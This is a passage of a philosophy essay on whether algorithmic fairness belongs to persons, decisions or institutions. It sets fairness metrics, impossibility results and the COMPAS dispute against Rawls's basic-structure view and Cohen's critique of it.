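# Is algorithmic fairness a personal virtue or a property of the basic structure?

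## Three things that can be fair: persons, decisions and institutions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether organisations treat people fairly when they use statistical or machine-learning systems to help make decisions. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers all contribute to it, and most of their work concerns tools that help allocate something people want or fear, such as a job, a loan or time in jail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that people who use the term are debating fairness itself in a new setting, not a special kind of fairness. They have therefore inherited a dispute from political philosophy about the site of distributive justice, meaning what its principles apply to. The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* set the terms of the modern debate, held that they apply to a society's main institutions. The philosopher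 G. A. Cohen replied that they also apply to the choices people make within those institutions.

A firm receives more applications than its staff can read, so it uses an algorithm to score applicants and choose whom to interview. The firm's engineers trained it on the records of past employees. An applicant who gets no interview and calls this unfair could mean several things. She may be accusing people, such as the engineers who never checked how the tool performs for women, or the manager who bought it and did not care. She may be objecting to the decision itself, whatever anyone's motives were, because somebody no better qualified got an interview. Or she may object only to the institutions behind them, such as the schools that prepared her badly and the law that lets every employer in her trade buy the same tool.

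One of these complaints can be justified when the others are not. An engineer may be conscientious and still build a tool that decides badly, or be careless and build a good one by luck. A tool may also correctly rank applicants by their present skill in a society that gave half of them no chance to acquire it.

### Justice in persons, acts and institutions

The personal sense is the oldest of these. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins with justice as a state of character that makes people disposed to act justly and wish to do so. In the wide sense of the word, the just person is law-abiding, and justice is the whole of virtue as it bears on other people. In the narrow sense, the just person is fair, and the opposite is someone greedy for more than a proper share of good things. Aristotle adds that distributions should be proportional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's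 *Justice as a Virtue* (2002) gives the example that someone who contributes twice as much as another should receive twice the return. An engineer who releases a screening tool she knows is faulty, because a delay would cost her a bonus, comes close to Aristotle's greedy person.

Philosophers disagree about whether the norms of justice or the virtue of justice comes first. On what the *Justice as a Virtue* entry calls a norm-prior account, the norms come first, and a just person is someone who reliably acts on them. A well-meaning engineer at the firm would then still need an account of what makes a selection fair, because her good character won't supply one. On a virtue-prior account, nobody can fully spell out the norms without drawing on the judgment of people who already have the virtue. No formula could then replace the engineer's judgment, and a statistical test would at best aid it.

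Rawls's theory is norm-prior, and its norms apply to institutions. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls justice "the first virtue of social institutions" and holds that a society must reform or abolish unjust laws and institutions however efficient they are. His subject is the basic structure, by which he means the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, taken as one system. He starts there chiefly because it affects people's lives so deeply and from birth.

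Rawls did not deny that other things can be just or unjust. The same chapter mentions persons and their dispositions, and also particular actions, "including decisions, judgments, and imputations". In an earlier article, also called *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he warns that justice means different things when applied to practices, particular actions or persons. The meanings are related but not identical, and Rawls took the one for practices to be basic. His treatment of Aristotle shows why. Aristotle's definition fits actions and persons, but it presupposes some account of what belongs to whom. Rawls argues that such entitlements very often derive from social institutions. To call the hiring manager grasping, one must first know what the applicant had a claim to.

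Rawls himself, however, says that principles that suit the basic structure may not suit the rules of private associations. A firm is a private association, so it is not obvious that his principles apply to its list of people to interview. Some recent writers think that algorithms change this. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that systems that decide who gets credit or an interview have begun to function less like technical instruments and more like institutions.

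Individual decisions can also be fair, and most technical work on algorithmic fairness concerns them. Rawls's word "imputations" suits a score, since a score attributes something to a person (skill, or a likelihood of repaying) before anyone acts on it. The traditional standard for decisions is consistency, which means treating like cases alike. Computers meet this standard easily, but *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter that uses automated hiring as a running example, observes that software can apply its rules uniformly and still place some groups at a disproportionate disadvantage. People who criticise a decision therefore usually also rely on a view about which similarities matter or which outcomes are acceptable. Fairness metrics are attempts to state such views exactly.

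### The main metrics

A fairness metric is a statistic used to test whether an algorithm treats individuals or groups fairly. The best known of those for individuals comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Individual fairness is the requirement that an algorithm treat similar individuals similarly, and they express it as an inequality that must hold for every pair of people x and y:

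D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the tool gives person x each possible outcome, D is the distance between two such sets, and d(x, y) is how much x and y differ with respect to the task. If the only outcomes are an interview and no interview, D can be the difference between two people's chances of an interview. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then have chances of 70% and 62%, but not 70% and 50%. A strict cut-off score violates the condition for people near the line, because the applicant just above it is certain to get an interview and the applicant just below it is certain not to. The framework of Dwork and colleagues therefore uses some randomness in decisions.

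*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this metric with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. The connection holds for the rule of like treatment but not for character, since a program can satisfy the inequality without wishing for anything. The hard part is choosing d, the measure of distance between people. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, gives the example of two applicants with one year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. No statistic can determine how far apart they are. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the distance measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision, for which they cite Rawls. So the most individual of the metrics depends on something like a public institution to supply its distance measure.

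The other metrics compare groups. Let Y be 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not, let Ŷ be 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 if not, and let G be the applicant's group, A or B. Pr(E | F) is the probability of E given F.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to select the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It compares only people with the same true status:

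Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this is equality of true positive rates (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. With y = 0, it is equality of false positive rates (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Hardt and colleagues call the first condition alone "equal opportunity". It is quite different from Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, the principle that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. The metric takes as given who is qualified when they apply, while Rawls's principle also covers how they became qualified.

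Two further metrics start from the tool's output and look at how often it is right. If the tool gives a score S, calibration requires each value of the score to go with the same frequency of success in both groups:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Some authors add that the frequency must equal the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Predictive parity makes the same comparison only among the people selected:

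Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of those selected who are qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, although the two conditions look similar. If most of A's selected applicants score far above the cut-off and most of B's only just clear it, a larger share of A's will be qualified, even though a given score carries the same chance of being qualified in both groups.

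### An example with two groups of applicants

Suppose the firm has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 |
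| Selected in all | 56 | 38 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified among those selected (PPV) | 86% | 63% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, since the tool selects 56 people from A and 38 from B. Predictive parity also fails, and a manager who notices this has a reason to trust a selected applicant from A more than one from B.

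We can't tell from the table whether individual fairness holds. It does hold if the tool gives each qualified applicant an 80% chance of acceptance and each unqualified one a 20% chance, and the agreed measure places equally qualified people at distance zero and all other pairs at least 0.6 apart. But suppose instead that the tool is certain to accept 48 particular qualified people from A and reject the other 12, who are just as qualified. The group statistics stay the same, so no group metric detects the complaint those 12 people have.

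The firm could reach demographic parity by selecting 56 people from B as well, but even a tool that found all 30 qualified people there would have to add 26 unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues make two related objections to the metric. First, it allows a firm to choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, so long as the percentages match. Choosing 56 people from B at random would yield about 17 who are qualified. Second, it rules out a perfect tool, which would select 60 people from A and 30 from B. Dwork and colleagues, who define fairness in terms of individuals, reach a related result. Their condition guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups are already close together on the chosen measure of similarity.

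All this assumes that the firm knows who is qualified. In practice, somebody must first define a good employee. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* stresses that such definitions reflect values and that people's chances to develop a talent depend on their social circumstances. Small numbers are also a problem. With 30 qualified applicants in B, one more or one fewer selection changes the true positive rate by over three percentage points, and Ferrara shows that standard audits often flag differences in small groups that are essentially noise.

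### Why unequal base rates force the metrics apart

The failure of predictive parity in the example is no accident of the numbers. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. In a group of N people the tool selects TPR × p × N who are qualified and FPR × (1 − p) × N who are not. Among those selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives an identity that Chouldechova states in slightly different notation:

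FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8, and for group B it is 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2. The first factor is 1.5 in A and about 0.43 in B, so for the two error rates to match, the middle factor, which depends only on PPV, has to differ in the opposite direction.

The tool would have the same PPV in both groups if it still selected 24 of B's qualified applicants but only 4 of its unqualified ones. Then 24 of the 28 people selected from B would be qualified, which is 86%, as in A. But the false positive rate in B would fall to 4 in 70, or just under 6%, while in A it would still be 20%. An unqualified applicant from A would be three and a half times as likely to get an interview as one from B. When base rates are unequal, the only useful way to avoid this conflict is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because PPV is then 100% and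 the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores. It considers calibration within each group together with two balance conditions, which require that qualified people have the same average score in both groups and that unqualified people do too. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a panel of human recruiters. It therefore bears on the fairness of persons, since even a fully virtuous recruiter would face the same conflict as the software.

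The conflict arises because calibration and the false positive rate count false positives as shares of different totals, as Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning*. Calibration uses the people who received a given score, while the false positive rate uses the people who in fact lack the trait. When the base rate is higher in one group, a calibrated tool flags more of its members, both rightly and wrongly, and fewer members lack the trait. Both changes raise the group's false positive rate. The encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness notes that the maxim about treating like cases alike can support either metric. Under equalized odds, people are alike when they are in fact qualified, whereas under predictive parity they are alike when the tool has given them the same verdict.

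The group metrics leave out the origin of the base rates. Hardt and colleagues call a metric "oblivious" if it depends only on the outcomes, the predictions and the group labels, and they prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that differ in their causes and perhaps in their fairness. Demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration and predictive parity are all oblivious. The figures of 60 and 30 would enter the formulas in the same way whether group B had worse schools or had applied in larger numbers on a whim.

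### The COMPAS dispute

Specialists in educational and employment testing had known about the conflict since the 1970s, as Long points out, but a news story made it famous. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS, software used across the United States to predict future crime, was biased against black people. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. Courts use the ratings in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

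The reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. They counted every score above 4 as higher risk. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 1,795 black defendants and 1,488 white defendants were not arrested again. COMPAS had rated 805 of these black defendants (45%) and 349 of these white defendants (23%) as higher risk. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

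Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and defended the tool by predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts gave the company some support, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk were arrested again. Each side had a true statistic and treated it as the test of fairness. Chouldechova showed that a single identity relates the two statistics to the base rate. That rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

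The identity does not fix how unequal the error rates had to be. If COMPAS had been equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups and equally reliable when it flagged someone, the difference in base rates in ProPublica's counts would alone have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remainder arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. It is therefore fair to say that the mathematics made a gap inevitable, but not a gap this large.

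The base rates also measure arrests rather than crimes, because ProPublica could observe only arrests. Long makes the same point about COMPAS itself. If police arrest black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A complaint about that part is a complaint about an institution, and it cannot be stated in terms of either party's statistic.

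According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of scholars had independently reached the impossibility result by the end of 2016. Kleinberg and his colleagues had initially hoped to repair the formula. Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. As her identity predicts, the same label then no longer meant the same thing for both groups, because the share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

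## Why Rawls made institutions the first subject of justice

### The two principles and their order

Rawls asked which principles free and equal people would agree on for the society they share. He imagined them choosing in what he called the original position, where nobody knows their own class, talents or aims, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. He argued that they would choose two principles.

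The first principle gives each person the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone else can also have. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) includes among them the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. He does not include freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it. An employer therefore can't use the first principle to argue that legal limits on its hiring methods violate its freedom of contract.

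The second principle governs social and economic inequalities. Its first part, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people's prospects not depend on the class they come from. This takes more than letting anyone apply for any job. Among other things, a society needs schools that serve children equally well whatever their parents earn. The second part, the difference principle, requires that any remaining inequalities be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

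Suppose a society can choose among three economies. In the first, everyone has an income of 20. In the second, the worst-off group has 25 and the best-off group has 60. In the third, the figures are 24 and 90. The second satisfies the difference principle because its worst-off group has the most. In a fourth economy, the worst-off group would have 28, but only because the law reserves the best jobs for certain families. Rawls would reject it, because fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle, and the basic liberties have priority over both. He argues that people excluded from those jobs could justly complain even if they earned more as a result, because they would miss the self-realisation that comes from doing skilled work well, which he considers one of the main human goods.

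The incomes in this example stand in for what Rawls calls primary goods, which are things people want whatever their other aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The incomes also belong to representative people rather than particular individuals. The difference principle compares the prospects attached to social positions, so an applicant who loses a job to someone richer can't invoke it just by comparing herself with that person. She has to show that the arrangement can't be justified to anyone in her position.

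### What belongs to the basic structure

Rawls defines an institution as a public system of rules that creates positions and attaches rights, duties and powers to them. Parliaments, trials, markets and systems of property are institutions in this sense. The basic structure is the way major institutions fit together, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape how people divide what they produce together. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), later a chapter of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says the basic structure includes the political constitution, the legally recognised forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the nature of the family.

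Rawls judges institutions as one system because looking at them separately can mislead. One unjust rule may partly compensate for another. A system may also be unjust even if none of its institutions is unjust on its own, for instance when one encourages expectations that another ignores. Schools might award a certificate on fair terms while employers select, also on fair terms, for quite different skills. The pupils who worked for the certificate would still have a complaint, though not against any one school or employer.

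Rawls admitted in 1971 that the edges of the basic structure are vague, and he later defended this because a sharp definition might prejudge what future conditions would call for. This leaves room for the recent view that AI systems belong to the structure. Young (2006), in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously*, finds that Rawls's formulations vary slightly while the core idea stays the same. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, however, draws three criteria from them. An institution might belong because it sets the fundamental terms of social cooperation, because it has a deep and pervasive effect on people's life chances, or because it coerces them. These criteria can give different answers. For example, a credit bureau that every lender consults may deeply affect people's life chances without coercing anyone. Coercion seems the least faithful of the three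 to Rawls, who, as Hodgson (2012) points out in *Why the Basic Structure?*, never explicitly gives it as his reason for starting with the basic structure.

Philosophers and lawyers also dispute whether Rawls's two principles apply to private law. According to *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, nearly everyone took Rawls to hold that they do not. If so, the principles do not apply directly to the contract law under which a firm buys a screening tool or hires an employee, although they do apply to taxes and schools.

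The family is the hardest case. In 1971 *Justice as Fairness* listed "the monogamous family" as a major institution, next to competitive markets. Yet the book as a whole set aside questions of justice within the family, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes, and Rawls took them up only late in his career. By then he required no particular form of family, so long as it raised children effectively and did not conflict with other political values. Some critics thought his principles left women unprotected at home. Rawls replied that the principles do not govern the family's internal life, so parents need not apply the difference principle to their children, but that the principles do constrain the family from outside, because wives are equal citizens and children are future citizens. He thought it intolerable, for example, that a husband could leave a marriage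 and take all his earning power with him.

This answer works better for divorce law than for housework. The family is part of the basic structure largely because it affects people's prospects, and much of that effect depends on how family members treat one another in matters the law leaves open. Cohen makes this difficulty central to his argument that justice also governs personal choices.

### Effects from the start of life

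Rawls conceded in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that *A Theory of Justice* had not sufficiently explained why the basic structure comes first. The reason the earlier book emphasises is that this structure affects people deeply and from the start. People are born into positions they did not choose, and those positions give them very different expectations. Rawls thinks that merit or desert cannot justify these inequalities, and his principles apply to them first.

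In later work, Rawls added that institutions shape people as well as reward them. An inborn talent is only a potential until someone trains it, and people fit their ambitions to what they can realistically expect. In the hiring example, this may explain much of the gap between the two groups' numbers of qualified applicants, as well as a difference in who thought of applying. Hodgson compares living under a basic structure to being born in the middle of a game that people cannot refuse to play and whose rules regulate much of their lives.

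These are good reasons to apply principles of justice to institutions, but weaker reasons to apply them only to institutions, because shared attitudes also influence people from birth. Rawls's other arguments are about what institutions can do that individuals can't.

### How fair transactions can undermine background justice

Rawls held that institutions must maintain the fair conditions under which people make agreements, which he called background justice. These conditions can erode "even though nobody acts unfairly", as he wrote in a passage from *Political Liberalism* that Abizadeh quotes. Suppose that parents buy houses near good schools, and every sale is fair. After a generation or two, prices may have sorted the children by their parents' wealth, and these children will later make their own agreements from very unequal positions. Rawls therefore rejected the libertarian philosopher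 Robert Nozick's view that if a society starts out just and everyone afterwards makes only honest and voluntary agreements, whatever results is also just.

In the same passage Rawls denies that stricter rules for individuals could solve the problem, because the consequences of their actions are too indirect and too far in the future. A couple selling a house cannot predict how the sale will affect a school's intake in thirty years, and a rule requiring them to try would be an excessive burden. A government can instead act on the accumulated results, by taxing inheritances or paying for education. Rawls compares such measures to the draft in professional basketball, in which the previous season's weakest teams choose first among the new players. Without the draft, the league might soon stop being competitive, even though the champions did nothing wrong by winning.

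### The division of labour

Rawls concludes that a society needs two kinds of principle. Some regulate the basic structure so that background justice lasts from one generation to the next, and others, such as the rules of contract, apply directly to what individuals and associations do. With both in place, people can pursue their own aims, knowing that institutions elsewhere are keeping the overall shares fair. Hodgson takes this to mean that people meet the demands of justice if they obey the rules of a just structure and do what is needed to sustain it. They need not try to benefit the worst off as much as possible through their personal choices.

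The difference principle therefore applies to things like taxation and economic policy, not to particular transactions. Rawls did not want legislators to consult it on every question either. He suggested that if the other principles were satisfied, a society might roughly meet it by adjusting one instrument, such as the amount of income exempt from tax. Recruiters could not apply it to each appointment, because they do not know how hiring one person instead of another affects the least advantaged group in the country.

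Abizadeh separates two claims in this argument. The first is that justice can't be complete without institutions that maintain background conditions, and the housing example supports it well. The second is that applying the principles only to institutions is the best way to achieve as much justice as possible. This claim is much stronger, and it depends on whether the institutions work. It is plausible where taxes and schools work as Rawls imagined. Where they don't, nobody secures fair shares if individuals leave that task to institutions.

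### Rules that people can know and check

Rawls describes an institution as a public system of rules, meaning that everyone taking part knows what the rules require of them and of others, and knows that the others know it too. This lets people form reliable expectations. A worker who knows the tax rates can plan around them, so taxation need not involve continual interference in individual dealings. In what Rawls calls a well-ordered society, the principles of justice are public too. Everyone accepts the same principles, knows that everyone else does, and has good reason to believe that the main institutions satisfy them. Some of Rawls's defenders later used this requirement against Cohen, arguing that nobody could check whether other people were following a principle for personal choices.

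Rawls recognises that not all rules are public in this way. Members of a smaller group within an institution may have rules that only they know, provided the rules serve generally accepted ends and do not adversely affect others. A hiring firm's secret scoring formula would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the people it affects most are outside the firm.

Publicity also has limits within Rawls's own theory. Anyone can read a constitution and see whether it protects free speech, but it is much harder to tell whether an economy satisfies the difference principle, and Rawls thought reasonable people would always differ about it. He advised against writing the principle into a constitution, partly because courts would enforce it badly. So people can know the tax rules and check whether others pay without being able to establish that the rules are just.

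### Pure procedural justice

These arguments come together in Rawls's account of what makes a distribution just. In *A Theory of Justice* he distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can relate to a fair outcome:

| | Is there a separate standard for the right outcome? | Does the procedure guarantee that outcome? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect procedural justice | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and takes the last piece |
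| Imperfect procedural justice | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure procedural justice | No | The outcome is fair because people followed a fair procedure | A series of fair bets |

Rawls wanted the distribution of income and wealth to be a case of pure procedural justice. If the basic structure is just and people comply with its rules, the resulting distribution is just, whatever it turns out to be. Nobody has to track how people's positions change relative to one another, and Rawls considered it a mistake to demand that every change be just when viewed in isolation.

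This idea applies only if people actually carried out the procedure, since almost any distribution could have come about through fair bets, and only if the background is just. Rawls relies on fair equality of opportunity to ensure that the background is just, and says that without it distributive justice could not be left to take care of itself. So a firm in an unjust society can't defend its list of interviews simply by saying that it followed the law.

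Screening applicants is closer to a trial than to a series of bets. It has a separate standard for the right result, which is that the tool should select the qualified applicants, and no available procedure is certain to meet it. Equalized odds and predictive parity both measure how a tool falls short of such a standard. They therefore assess a different kind of procedural justice from the one on which Rawls based his account of distributive shares.

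### What the principles leave to other standards

Rawls also applies justice to individual conduct. His standard of formal justice requires people who administer rules to apply them impartially and to treat cases alike when the rules class them as alike. A judge who takes a bribe violates this standard, and Rawls calls people unjust to the extent that their character inclines them to such conduct. But he also warns that officials could run a slave society with perfect consistency, and software can likewise apply an unjust formula consistently.

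Suppose that the basic structure is just and a firm hires applicant A over applicant B, who was plainly better. The decision may be unjust, and Rawls can agree that it is, but he did not design his two principles to settle the matter, and they can't rank two applicants for one job. They apply to the firm only indirectly. Fair equality of opportunity requires laws against some kinds of discrimination, and the firm may have broken one if it rejected B because of her sex. Similarly, Rawls says, a church may expel heretics but may not burn them, because the law must protect liberty of conscience. Within such limits, firms, universities and churches need their own principles, suited to their purposes. Rawls later called this subject local justice and did not try to work it out systematically.

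His warning that the two principles may not fit private associations thus concerns where they apply and does not mean that associations may do as they please. In 1971 he hoped that a sound theory of the basic structure would, with suitable changes, help answer some other questions of justice. But he resisted applying the difference principle everywhere. The economist John Harsanyi had criticised maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off position is best, as a basis for morality. Rawls replied in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that he had never proposed it as one. The difference principle is a maximin principle for the basic structure only, and other principles constrain it even there.

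### The natural duty of justice

Rawls gives individuals duties towards the basic structure. The most important is the natural duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with existing just institutions that apply to them, and to help bring about just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so without too much sacrifice. This duty binds everyone, whether or not they have agreed to anything, whereas people take on what Rawls calls obligations through voluntary acts such as making a promise, accepting an office or using the opportunities that a just institution offers. Rawls adds that people in privileged positions are likely to have more of these obligations. Everyone also has natural duties that do not depend on institutions, including duties not to harm others and to help people in need when the risk or loss to themselves is not excessive.

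On Rawls's view, then, an engineer who builds hiring software has duties of justice and morality. She must obey a just law against discrimination, and she must not knowingly release a tool that injures people. If a just society would have a law requiring firms to test such tools and hers does not, she should help to get one passed, for instance by giving evidence to legislators.

How much the natural duty of justice requires of the engineer depends on how just her society is. Rawls worked out his principles mainly for a well-ordered society, in which nearly everyone complies with just institutions, although he called the problems of injustice the pressing and urgent ones. Under just institutions, she would mostly have to comply. Under unjust ones, she could have to do a great deal to help create better arrangements, and Rawls does not say how great a burden would be too much. But the duty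 never requires her to accept a lower salary than she could bargain for so that the least advantaged can have more, an omission that Cohen attacked.

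## Cohen's argument that justice also governs personal choices, and the replies

In his Stanford lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), G. A. Cohen argued that Rawls's principles allow much less inequality than Rawls supposed. Some of Rawls's defenders replied that those principles apply to the basic structure, not to what people do within it. Cohen responded in *Where the Action Is: On the Site of Distributive Justice* (1997), which his 2008 book largely reprints (*Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)*, Crooked Timber, 2009).

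Cohen argues in the article that principles of distributive justice apply to choices the law leaves open, such as which job to take and how much pay to hold out for. He took his slogan, "the personal is political", from feminism. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, Estlund (1998) also sees in it Marx's 1844 charge that liberal politics splits each person into a public-spirited citizen and a selfish private individual.

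### The incentives argument

Defenders of high pay often argue that talented people produce more when they can earn more, and that the worst off gain from the extra output. Rawls accepted this argument as a justification for some inequality under the difference principle. Cohen used "talented" to mean only that people can command a high salary and will vary how much they produce according to its size. They may owe that position to luck rather than ability.

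Cohen did not reject the difference principle. He argued that people who accept it can't defend their high pay in this way:

1. The difference principle permits an inequality only if it is necessary to make the worst off better off than they would otherwise be.
2. Rawls designed the principle for a society whose members accept it, so the talented accept it too.
3. In the usual case, the talented could do the same work for ordinary pay. Higher pay is necessary only because they are unwilling to.
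4. People who accept the principle cannot justify their pay as necessary when their own unwillingness makes it so.
5. A society that satisfies the principle therefore needs more than just laws. It also needs an egalitarian ethos, meaning shared attitudes that lead people to promote equality in choices the law leaves open.

In the earlier example, the worst-off group has 25 and the best-off group has 60, while strict equality would give everyone 20. Rawls would compare 25 with 20 and conclude that the inequality helps the worst off. But if these are the only two groups and they are the same size, everyone would have 42.5 if the government equalized incomes through taxes and transfers and the talented kept working as before. Cohen asked what rules this out. The talented have the skill and energy to do the same work, so the only obstacle is that they would choose to work less.

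In the lectures, Cohen distinguishes a strict reading of the difference principle from a lax one. On the strict reading, an inequality counts as necessary only if it would be necessary whatever people intended. On the lax reading, it also counts if people's intentions make it necessary. Cohen thought Rawls needed the lax reading to justify incentives, but that only the strict reading suits a society whose members believe in the principle.

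Cohen's lectures begin with the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of such cuts argued that the rich would work harder and the poor would benefit. Cohen compares this with an argument a kidnapper might give a child's parents: children should be with their parents; this child will not return unless the parents pay; so the parents should pay. The parents may well have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't use the argument to justify his conduct to them, because he makes its second premise true. Cohen uses the comparison to show that a sound argument for a policy may fail to justify the conduct of the people who make the policy necessary. He was not suggesting that high earners are as bad as kidnappers.

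Cohen accepted that his argument has limits. Some jobs are dangerous or exhausting, and extra pay for them may compensate for the burden, which makes people more equal overall. Some people may also be unable, rather than unwilling, to do a job without more money. And if talented people will not work for less, a government may be right to let them earn more, since the alternative is worse for the poor. Cohen claims that such a society is still not fully just, even if its government has chosen the best available policy.

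Cohen also did not want the state to assign people to jobs. Suppose a woman would rather be a gardener for £20,000 than a doctor for £20,000, but would rather be a doctor for £50,000 than either. Cohen argues that society can keep equality, her medical work and her freedom if she chooses to be a doctor for £20,000 because she believes in equality. Otherwise, it must pay her £50,000 and give up equality, let her garden and give up her medical work, or force her to practise medicine and give up her freedom. Nobody forces her to make the egalitarian choice, just as nobody forces people to keep promises that no court would enforce. Most replies to Cohen concern the harder question of whether justice can require this choice of someone who would much prefer gardening.

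### The basic structure objection and Cohen's dilemma

The basic structure objection, as Cohen called it, is that he was wrong to apply the difference principle to personal choices, because it applies only to the basic structure. A talented person who bargains for a high salary is making a choice within that structure. On this view, if the tax system and other institutions make the worst off as well off as possible, given how people behave in the market, the structure satisfies the principle and the resulting distribution is just.

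Cohen first replies that this does not fit what Rawls says about people in a just society. Rawls connects the difference principle with fraternity, which he describes as not wanting more unless this benefits people who have less, much as family members might. He says the worst off can keep their dignity because inequalities work to their advantage. He also says that citizens act from principles of justice in their daily lives and in doing so realise their nature as moral persons. Cohen asks how citizens can celebrate this when, in a phrase Estlund quotes, they are "out for the most that they can get in the market".

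Cohen recognised that this reply was not decisive. Rawls could keep his focus on institutions and withdraw the remarks about fraternity and dignity. His picture of a just society would then be less attractive, but he would not contradict himself.

The second reply is a dilemma about what the basic structure includes. Suppose first that it includes only institutions that the law backs with coercion, such as property, taxation and the courts. Then the structure is clearly distinct from the choices people make within it. But Rawls started with the basic structure mainly because it affects people deeply and from birth, and coercive institutions are not the only ones that do. Family law may treat husbands and wives identically while custom leaves the housework and the children to wives, and daughters may grow up expecting less from life as a result. If effects are what matter, it would be arbitrary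 to count the law and ignore the custom.

Suppose instead that the basic structure also includes informal institutions such as the family. Legislators make the law and courts enforce it, so the law exists separately from most people's everyday choices. The custom that wives do the housework, by contrast, exists because husbands and wives keep following it, and because they and their neighbours disapprove of people who don't. Cohen grants that a custom and the choices people make under it are different concepts, but he denies that principles of justice could apply to one and not the other. If he is right, the same argument applies to the market, because expectations about what a senior manager should earn are also partly custom.

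The dilemma arises because coercion and pervasive impact, two of the criteria Abizadeh finds in Rawls, pick out different institutions. It does not follow from the dilemma that each person must apply the difference principle to each choice. Someone might agree that a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife acts unjustly, but think this is because he violates some other principle, such as a duty to share burdens fairly.

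The article says that Cohen's fundamental concern is the pattern of benefits and burdens in society, which structure and choices together produce. Macleod (2012), in *The Domain of Distributive Justice*, accordingly considers states of affairs, as well as institutions and personal choices, as possible sites of distributive justice. On this reading, Cohen judges the distribution first, and judges laws and choices because both help to produce it. Rawls's account of pure procedural justice instead starts with a just structure and derives a just distribution from it.

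### Executive pay and injustice without blame

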